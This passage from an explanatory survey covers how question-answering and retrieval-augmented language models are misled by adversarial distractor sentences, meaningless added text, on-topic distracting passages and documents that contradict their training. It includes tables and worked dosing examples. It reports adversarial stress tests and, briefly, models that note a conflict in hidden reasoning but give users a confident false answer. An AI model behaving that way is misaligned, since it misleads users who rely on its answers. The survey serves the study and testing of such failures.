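The new sentence is about NBC and foreign distribution, so the original paragraph still gives the only answer to the question about ABC and domestic distribution. If the program cannot change any word of the question, it adds no sentence, because an added one would give a second answer to the same question. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which a model had failed and found one faulty sentence, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

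F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. Across 16 models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to about 47 with AddOneSent. AddSent lowered the average by about ten points more because it chooses the most harmful sentence for each model.

People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent but only to 89.2 with AddOneSent. AddSent counts the worst result from up to five groups of people, and one of them is likely to make an unrelated mistake. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures, compared with 27.3% for people.

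Models were more likely to keep the right answer when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Models also kept the right answer more often when the question was short. Changing one word of a short question can remove most of its resemblance to the added sentence, while a long question still shares many words with it.

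Both patterns suggest that the models relied heavily on matching words. The torvexine protocol shows why a paraphrase test can miss this. A program that finds the sentence sharing the most words with the question and returns the dose in it would answer "20 mg" to the nurse's original question, and also to "How much torvexine can an adult with an eGFR of 25 take per day at most?" It would look both accurate and consistent. But the distractor about caldrenone contains 14 of the 16 words in the original question, and the sentence with the right dose contains only 9, so adding the distractor would change the program's answer to 60 mg and reveal its overstability.

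Jia and Liang also searched for ten-word strings that would mislead a model, without requiring them to be grammatical or meaningful. These strings lowered the average F1 of four models to 6.7, but they worked best on the model used in the search. Strings that cut one model's F1 to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent's meaningful sentences carried over to other models much better. Those chosen for the same model left the other three between 33 and 40.

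### Why retraining on one pattern taught a shortcut

Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs that contained distractors. This raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 but helped little against different distractors. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 before retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

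In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested this explanation on a stronger model. They made a more varied training set by inserting distractors at random positions and using real answers to other questions as the fake answers. The table gives F1 scores after each kind of training.

| Training data | No distractor | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random position | At start, different fake answers |
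|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the distractors affected scores more than the choice of fake answers did. A model trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.8 when they were also at the start in the test and 60.2 when they were at the end. A model trained with the fixed list of fake answers scored less than 4 points lower when the test used different ones.

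All of these tests used sentences built in the same basic way, so the model might still fail on a different kind of distractor. The results show that a high score on a published distractor test can be misleading if the developer trained the model on similar examples. A tester can check for this by changing where the distractors appear and what they say.

### Measuring changes that cancel out

AddSent's distractors closely resemble the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, instead added meaningless text. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed those that are common in English, and joined the rest into ten blocks of 10,000 tokens. They placed each block before questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA; GPQA-Diamond; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

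These questions came without a passage to answer from, so the results concern how unrelated text affects a model's recall and reasoning, not its reading of a document.

For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers without the added text and two answers with each of the ten blocks, which also makes 20. The change for question i, written Δᵢ, is the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. They then calculated two measures:

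- *Instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction: the mean of |Δᵢ|.
- *Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the 10% of questions that got worse by the most.

The table gives an invented test with ten questions.

| Question | Correct without added text | Correct with added text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | −60 points |
| 2 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | −20 points |
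| 3 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +50 points |
| 4 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +30 points |
| 5 to 8 | 20 of 20 each | 20 of 20 each | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 of 20 each | 0 of 20 each | 0 |

Accuracy is 64% in both conditions because the gains and losses each total 80 points. Instability is (60 + 20 + 50 + 30)/10, or 16 points. The worst 10% is question 1, so worst-tail degradation is 60 points. Someone who asked only that question would find the model far less reliable.

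As with reworded questions, random variation inflates both measures. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers differs by about 13 percentage points on average. Instability includes these differences in either direction, and worst-tail degradation is based on the largest falls, some of which are due to chance.

To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which the added text had no effect. They drew both sets of answers from the model's answers without added text, calculated the two measures, and subtracted the simulated averages from the real results. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this lowered worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0 points, so about half of the apparent harm was noise.

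The researchers describe this as a correction for the noise floor, not an unbiased estimate. As a check, they used half of the answers to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the fall. This gave a fall of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, close to the corrected figure.

### Results for current models

The main experiment ran the models with reasoning off, or at its lowest level where it could not be turned off. These are the corrected results for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro.

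| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. Of the models without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was the steadiest across the four benchmarks, with instability of at most 4.9 points and worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest losses, with worst-tail degradation of 53.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 51.6 points on SimpleQA.

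The highest instability was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA-Diamond, but most of that was improvement, since the model's accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Low instability can also reflect low initial accuracy. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 points, but it initially answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

With the meaningless text added, some of GPT-5.4's answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. GPT-5.4 correctly computed 22 / 2 + 9 as 20 without the text, but when the text was included, it added 11 and 9 and got 19. Another question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer could sell a saw without a short-term loss. GPT-5.4 wrongly included overheads when it saw the question alone, but correctly left them out when the meaningless text came first.

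### Which questions change

The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which each model worsened most also overlapped little between models. On average, two models' lists shared 9% of their combined questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

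Measurement noise, which can hide a real correlation, does not explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

A tester therefore cannot use one model's failures to predict another's. The model's own uncertainty is slightly more useful. GPT-5.4's performance with added text tended to change more on questions it had answered inconsistently without that text (a correlation of 0.21), but this inconsistency did not predict whether performance would improve or worsen.

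Even ten tokens of meaningless text caused some instability. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with the length of the text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with a short distractor is therefore of little use for predicting which questions would fail with a long one.

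More natural text also made GPT-5.4 less stable, whether it was random web pages, random real words or earlier questions with their answers. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task.

Reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where most errors are wrongly recalled facts. The main results probably overstate the problem for people who use these models with reasoning on.

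*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on small, older open models. The experiments examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on when choosing the next one. When irrelevant text came before the question, some heads shifted part of their attention to it and contributed less to the correct answer. Preventing about ten heads in each model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

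Adding text on the same subject can raise a model's score for the right answer. In Kukreja and colleagues' example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" first lowered its score for "Berlin", but "The capital of France is Paris" raised it, probably because that sentence shows the model what kind of answer to give.

### On-topic passages beside the right one

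In a RAG system, the unhelpful passages are usually related to the question, because the retriever picks passages that resemble it. A search for the torvexine limit might return the protocol along with a page on torvexine's side effects and the dosing rules for a related drug.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure how misleading such a passage is. They give the model only the question and a passage that does not answer it, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contains no answer. The *distracting effect* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

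distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

They called a passage hard if this measure was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2, then placed one such passage beside the right one. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on Natural Questions. A weak passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5 points. With a hard passage, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell least, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

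One question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but describes the belief that the song features in that film as a popular misconception, so the two passages do not conflict. A small Falcon model still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Better search can make this problem worse, because the irrelevant passages it returns are the ones that look most like answers. Among the passages that did not contain the answer, those the retriever ranked higher were more distracting, and re-ranking the results with a second program made the top-ranked ones even more distracting.

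A passage that misled one model tended to mislead the others, whereas the effects of meaningless text differed between models. Jia and Liang found the same contrast between meaningful sentences and strings of unrelated words, although the two studies measured different things. Different models can misread a plausible sentence in the same way, but meaningless text has no meaning for them to misread. Testers can therefore reuse on-topic distractors across models with more confidence than they can reuse meaningless text.

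*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with newer models and whole documents. The test used 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as research papers and financial reports, and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each to the input. In one version, the added documents were on the same topic but did not contain the answer. In the other, they were random documents of similar length, which helps separate the effect of topic from the effect of length.

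With four on-topic documents, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7%, but with four random documents it fell only to 74.8%. Grok 4.3's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 68.2% with on-topic documents and to 70.7% with random ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell only slightly with on-topic documents, from 73.3% to 72.6%.

These effects are small. GPT-5 mini's score fell by about 15 questions, and the researchers ran each test only once. The on-topic documents were also slightly longer than the random ones. The scoring counted "Not answerable" as wrong, so the results do not show how often a model took its answer from the wrong document and how often it found no answer.

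*VELD-QA* (2026) tests some of the strongest recent models. It compares their answers when given only the right pages of a long document with their answers when given the top three pages found by a search. The table includes only its results for searches that found all the right pages, so missing evidence cannot explain the drop in performance.

| Study | Model | Added text | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
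| Amiraz and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | One hard distracting passage | 11.1 points |
| Amiraz and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | One hard distracting passage | 5.9 points |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Four on-topic documents | 5.6 points |
| Luo and colleagues | Grok 4.3 | Four on-topic documents | 6.2 points |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Four on-topic documents | 0.7 points |
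| *VELD-QA* | Claude models and GPT-6 Astra | Other pages found by the search | 1.9 to 4.2 points |
| *VELD-QA* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other pages found by the search | 19.9 points |
| *VELD-QA* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other pages found by the search | 25.9 points |

The studies used different questions and different amounts of added text, so their figures are only roughly comparable. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, a failed search lowered accuracy by 35 to 39 points, while extra pages lowered it far less.

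The two Gemini models, both from 2025, had much more trouble. In 87% of the errors they made with all the right pages present, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the model read the page correctly. The gap between the two set-ups disappeared on questions about single-page charts, where the model received the same page in both. This suggests that the extra pages caused the gap.

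Each fall in the table is a difference between averages. Answers to some questions may have improved when the researchers added text, as happened in the experiments with meaningless text. If so, more answers changed than these figures suggest.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects. With misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue fell from 87.3 to 37.4, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 80.0 to 67.2. The paper does not make clear whether the passages containing the answer stayed in the input, so missing evidence may explain part of the fall.

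Its headline drop of about 80% should also be read with caution, because it is the fall in a small DeepSeek model's harmonic mean over 11 tests, and a harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score. The model's score on one test, which involved using software tools for retail customers, fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when distractors were present, which seems to contradict the benefit of reasoning that Zhang and colleagues observed. But Lee and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, without changing how much reasoning they asked for. A distractor that misleads a model may also make it write more before it answers. Reasoning may also help a model recover from meaningless text but give it more chances to build on a plausible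 distractor. A tester could distinguish these explanations by keeping the on-topic distractors fixed and varying only the reasoning setting.

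## When the supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training

It is easier to tell whether a model used a supplied passage when the passage contradicts its training than when the two agree, because each source leads to a different answer. With the altered paracetamol page, an answer of "3 g" suggests that the model used the page, while "4 g" suggests that it relied on training.

The test works only if the model already knows the fact, because a passage cannot contradict knowledge the model lacks. Researchers usually check this by first asking the question without the passage. *Task Matters* counted a fact as known only if the model gave the same answer to several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that every model it tested answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

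### Which source should win

Whether the model should follow the passage depends on what the person asking needs. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example in which the model should follow the passage because it is newer. A model trained before the 2026 football World Cup would name Argentina as world champions, but if the passage reports that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model should answer "Spain". A passage can also take precedence because it has authority over the question, as a hospital's own dose limit does for its nurses.

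A model is wrong to follow a false passage when the person wants the truth. One article used in *Task Matters* recommends that people with toothache avoid painkillers, remove the decayed part of the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. The model should reject this advice if someone with toothache asks what to do, but report it accurately if someone asks what the article recommends, perhaps to decide whether to take it down.

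The same article shows how a conflict can distort the scoring. A model was asked to use the article to answer whether people can treat toothache at home. Its reply matched the article and the expected answer, "yes", but GPT-4o, which was judging the replies, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human markers less than the markers agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

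A page that gives 3 g could reflect a new policy or a typing error, and a model often cannot determine which. Luo and colleagues argue that the model should show the user the conflict. The reply "The page gives a limit of 3 g a day, but the usual adult limit is 4 g" would help the nurse in either case, but a test that accepts only one of the two figures cannot credit it properly. Augenstein notes that researchers have done little work on when a passage should override what a model learned in training.

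### Two early studies with opposite results

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

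The researchers mainly tested T5, a language model of the time, after training it further on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the old answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on NewsQA up to 75%.

They summarised the results with the *memorization ratio*:

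memorization ratio = old answers ÷ (old answers + new answers)

The ratio leaves out the many answers that were neither the old one nor the new one. A model that gives the old answer to 20% of questions, the new one to 48% and something else to 32% has a ratio of 29%, even though it follows the passage less than half the time. The editing itself, rather than the conflict, probably caused some of the other answers. When the researchers replaced a name with another name for the same person, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

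The version trained on Natural Questions had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that training. The model may not have known many of the answers to the new questions, because the check for prior knowledge gave it the original passage instead of testing it closed-book. On the training questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

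Much of this behaviour seems to have come from how the researchers trained the models. Each training question came with a retrieved passage that did not always contain the answer, so a model could do better by memorising answers. The memorisation ratio was higher when the passages contained the answer less often. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

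Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model first answered a question closed-book and wrote background text supporting its answer. The researchers then made two kinds of conflicting passage. They made the first kind by swapping names in the model's own text, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", although it was told to answer from the passage. For the second kind, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a wrong answer. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, home to the royal palace and the seat of government.

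The models often did not adopt a name swapped into an existing passage, but they mostly followed fluent passages written from scratch. The same models were tested on both kinds, so differences between models cannot explain the result. Unlike the passages written from scratch, those with a swapped name still contained clues to the original answer, such as the Washington Monument. The passages written from scratch also included invented supporting details, so fluency may not be the only reason the models followed them.

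When given two fluent passages that contradicted its answer and none that supported it, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and creative works. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9%, and the highest among the eight models was 15.8%. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the ratios varied more, from 2.6% to 44.9%.

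Xie and colleagues also supplied two passages together, one supporting the model's remembered answer and one contradicting it. GPT-4's ratio on PopQA rose to 65.4%, and ChatGPT's to 43.0%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports the remembered answer. But when the supplied text contains both answers, a model that chooses the remembered one may have taken it from the text. Passage order also had a large effect on some models. Llama2-7B chose the remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

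Later papers sometimes reduce this disagreement to two numbers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts a 47% rate of keeping trained answers in the 2021 study with a 96% rate of following the passage in the 2023 one. The 2021 paper gives no overall figure, only separate results that vary widely between question sets. The 96% probably comes from ChatGPT's ratio of 3.7%, the result for one model given two passages. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because current models differ greatly from those they tested.

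### The passage alone, after an answer, and with an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of conflicting passages disagree partly because they put models in different situations. Some give the model only a passage and a question, while others also show it its own answer or instruct it which source to use. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions from PopQA, each with a one-sentence passage that contained a false answer. For example, one passage named David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed.

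The models received the sentence in four main ways:

- Alone: the false sentence, followed by the question.
- Reminder: one message that quoted the model's closed-book answer as something it had said, then gave the false sentence and the question.
- Earlier answer: a conversation in which the model had already answered the question, followed by a message with the false sentence and the question again.
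- Own knowledge: an instruction to answer from its own knowledge and not from the document, which "may contain errors".

The last of these used only 100 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Alone | Reminder | Earlier answer | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
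| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Claude followed the supplied sentence almost every time when given that sentence alone, but 14 percentage points less often when it had already given an answer in the conversation. GPT-5.5 showed about the same drop, but only when its answer appeared as an earlier turn. Quoting the answer back to it in a single message made almost no difference.

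The paper attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation, but the wording changed too. The message after the model's earlier answer included a statement that a new source disagreed. That statement could account for some of the drop, since it might make a model less likely to accept the supplied sentence even if the model had not answered before. Testing a version with the statement but no earlier answer would separate the two effects.

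DeepSeek gave the passage's answer in 53.4% of its replies, kept its own answer in only about 21%, and gave neither in 25.5%.

### How well known the fact is

Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in training data. When the models had already answered, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 did so for 94.6% and 71.0%, although the paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% for well-known facts. From the least-viewed to the most-viewed group, Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8% and DeepSeek's from 64.4% to 43.4%, while Gemini's hardly changed.

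A regression across all the questions gave a similar result. Each time page views rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a model followed the sentence fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. With the sentence alone, only Llama showed a large difference, from 94.7% to 72.0%.

Part of this pattern may reflect whether the models knew the facts. The study kept questions that a model had answered wrongly without a passage, and the models' closed-book accuracy was only 40% to 62%. For an obscure film, the false sentence may have contradicted only a guess. In the reminder version, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its closed-book answer was wrong and 56.6% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. The regression did not control for whether the closed-book answer was correct, so it cannot separate facts the model had learned firmly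 from facts it merely knew.

Other studies also suggest that familiarity matters for only some models. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on false statements about capital cities. Seventeen were clearly more likely to give the memorised capital for countries whose names appear more often in ordinary text. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such relationship, possibly because it had seen so much text that it had learned even the rarer capitals firmly.

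Augenstein reports that a passage is less likely to change a model's answer about a fact that changes over time than about one that never changes. Users would want the opposite, since a newer passage is most useful for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found no similar effect. But most of the questions were about films, books and other works, whose directors and authors do not change, so the number of edits is probably a poor measure of whether the fact itself was stable.

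### What instructions can do

In the three-situation study, the instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it, but Llama and DeepSeek still did in more than half of the cases counted. Familiarity also had an effect, with Llama following the false sentence for 55.9% of the least familiar facts and 27.3% of the most familiar.

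The percentages for this instruction leave out replies that gave neither answer. Combined with the results for each level of familiarity, they imply that 34 of Claude's 100 replies and 49 of Gemini's gave neither. Claude therefore kept its trained answer on about 61 of the 100 questions, and the paper's 92.4% is a share of only the 66 replies that gave one of the two answers. Claude clearly obeyed the instruction not to use the document, but it often gave no recognisable answer of its own.

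The instruction also contained a hint that the document might be wrong. A model could have ignored the sentence because it was told to use its own knowledge, because of the hint, or both. A hospital that wants a model to check its documents could use either, but finding out which one works would require testing them separately.

*Task Matters* found that instructions were much less effective with longer and more convincing passages. Its questions had four options, and the model had to explain its choice before answering. When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 71.8% with an implausible conflicting passage and to 33.7% with a plausible one.

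GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the reverse instruction, to ignore its own knowledge and answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible and contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. The other five models in that study, all smaller and older, also scored lower when the passage conflicted with their knowledge. The drop almost disappeared when the task was to copy a sentence that answered the question, which requires little knowledge of the subject.

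These results probably differ from Jeripity Venkata's because both the passages and the models were different. A single sentence that directly answers the question is easy to find and to ignore. A longer passage may require the model to work out the answer, and it gives more reasons to accept a false claim.

### Limits of one-sentence conflicts

One-sentence passages make it easy to compare situations, but testers learn less from them about how a model handles a real document. Manuals and clinical guidelines, for example, surround a claim with conditions, explanations and references. Xie and colleagues found that length alone could matter. When they gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it, the model chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when they cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer. Cutting down the supporting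 passage made almost no difference.

Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect in all 31 models they tested. Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer by a median of 19 percentage points. The increase was 1 point for some models and 57 points for one.

The false answers in the three-situation study were also sometimes absurd, because a program picked them at random from the answers to other questions of the same type. It named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. It also named the film director John Farrow as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, decades after he died. A model that rejects such claims may be detecting that they are impossible rather than recalling the right answer.

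Jeripity Venkata checked whether this could explain the effect of familiarity by removing the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence when it was given the sentence alone. In a minority of those cases, Llama had resisted because the claim was impossible. Without the 60 questions, the effect of familiarity after an earlier answer was less than half as strong, though still statistically significant. Removing them also removes many of the facts most familiar to Llama, so the true effect probably lies between the two results.

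The scoring adds a smaller error because the program that searched each reply for words from the expected answers ignored words shorter than six characters. A reply that gave only a short surname could therefore match neither answer.

### More realistic false documents

Luo and colleagues made their conflicting passages harder to dismiss. They started with 150 university-level questions on health, psychology and economics and chose the most believable wrong answer to each. They kept the 86 questions that were suitable and that all five of their models reliably answered correctly. A language model then wrote documents supporting the wrong answers, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article.

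When given one of these documents and a multiple-choice question, the models usually chose the document's answer. They were misled least often on FaithEval, an older test whose passages contain openly absurd claims. Across all the tests, the models pointed out in only about a third of their replies that the document conflicted with what they had learned. When they did, they were much more likely to answer correctly. GPT-5.4 pointed out conflicts most often.

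Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in their answers to the user. Many chat services hide that reasoning by default, so a user would see only a confident answer. In other cases, the model pointed out the conflict but still gave the document's answer.

The researchers then put the documents into everyday requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Models nearly always pointed out the conflict with the least plausible documents, but did so only about a quarter of the time with the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Most models were no more cautious when the public would rely on what they wrote.

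These results suggest that models warn users mainly about errors users could have noticed themselves. But the plausibility ratings came from the models, not from subject experts. Models also sometimes reported a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer. These reports could be false alarms, or the documents could have contained other mistakes.

According to Augenstein, text that real searches return rarely contradicts what a model learned in training, and tests with artificial passages overestimate how often models reject what they are given. A RAG system may therefore ignore its documents less often in normal use than in such tests. The rare conflicts can still matter a great deal if the document is an altered clinical guideline or an incorrect copy of a statute.

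### How the claim and the question are worded

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of a false claim affects whether a model accepts it. They expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, such as "The capital of France is definitely London" and "I've heard that London is the capital of France." They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model counted as following the claim only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They tested 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analyzed each model only on facts it got right without the claim.

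Averaged across the models, six kinds of wording were significantly more persuasive than expected by chance: sentences addressed to a child, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four were significantly less persuasive: counterfactuals, questions, claims weakened by words such as "might", and reports of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London."

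Some of these differences are reasonable. The World Factbook is a more reliable source than someone's brother, and a statement that something might be true gives less reason to believe it than a statement that it is true. When a claim is presented as a supposition, the model is meant to treat it as true for the moment, so answering accordingly may not be a mistake. Changing an answer because the claim is worded formally or addressed to a child is harder to justify, since neither makes the claim more likely to be true.

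Larger Llama and Gemma models tended to accept fewer false claims than smaller ones. In most cases, models trained to follow instructions also accepted fewer than the versions they were built from, but the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B accepted them about 18 points more often.

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false claim the same and changed the question. After a statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", some prompts asked "What is the capital of Poland?" and others gave the model a sentence to complete, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer differed by 95 percentage points between these two forms. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 80 points, so the maximum is unclear. Either figure is far larger than the changes in average accuracy that ordinary paraphrases cause.

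The two forms are not strict paraphrases. "Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, and completing a sentence is a different task from answering a question. The models were also fairly small, and some, such as GPT-2, were many years old. Still, the result shows that how often a model follows the passage, when measured with one form of question, may not hold for another.

Unrelated text between the claim and the question could also change whether a model relied on the claim or on its training. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, gave the false capital from 29% to 93%. Several newer models gave the false capital less often when unrelated text was added, by up to 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in the Ministral family.

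### What this means for paraphrase tests

An ordinary paraphrase test usually supplies a passage that agrees with what the model learned in training, so it cannot detect when the model switches between the two. Suppose a model learned that the paracetamol limit is 4 g, and a tester asks about the limit in ten wordings. The model answers five from the passage and five from training. If the passage also gives 4 g, all ten answers match and pairwise agreement is 100%. If the passage gives 3 g, five answers are "3 g" and five are "4 g". Only 20 of the 45 pairs then agree, so the score falls to 44%, even though the model used its sources in the same way.

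Some of these changes may be correct. The question "According to this page, what is the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day?" is about what the page contains, while "How much paracetamol can an adult safely take in a day?" is about what is actually safe. If the page gives the usual limit of 4 g, the two questions have the same answer and are easily mistaken for paraphrases. If it gives 3 g, a model can reasonably answer "3 g" to the first and "4 g" to the second, or mention both figures.

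A tester can avoid this ambiguity by putting the same instruction before every version of the question, such as "Answer from the hospital's page even if other sources differ." The wording of the question should then have no effect on which source is authoritative. If a formal version still gets "3 g" and a casual one "4 g", the model has failed to follow the instruction consistently.

Each wording also needs its own conversation. If the tester asks all ten in one conversation, the model's first answer may influence the other nine. The test would then partly measure the model's tendency to keep to an answer it has already given. In the three-situation study, that tendency was enough to change how often Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the passage.

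## Tests with supplied legal and medical knowledge

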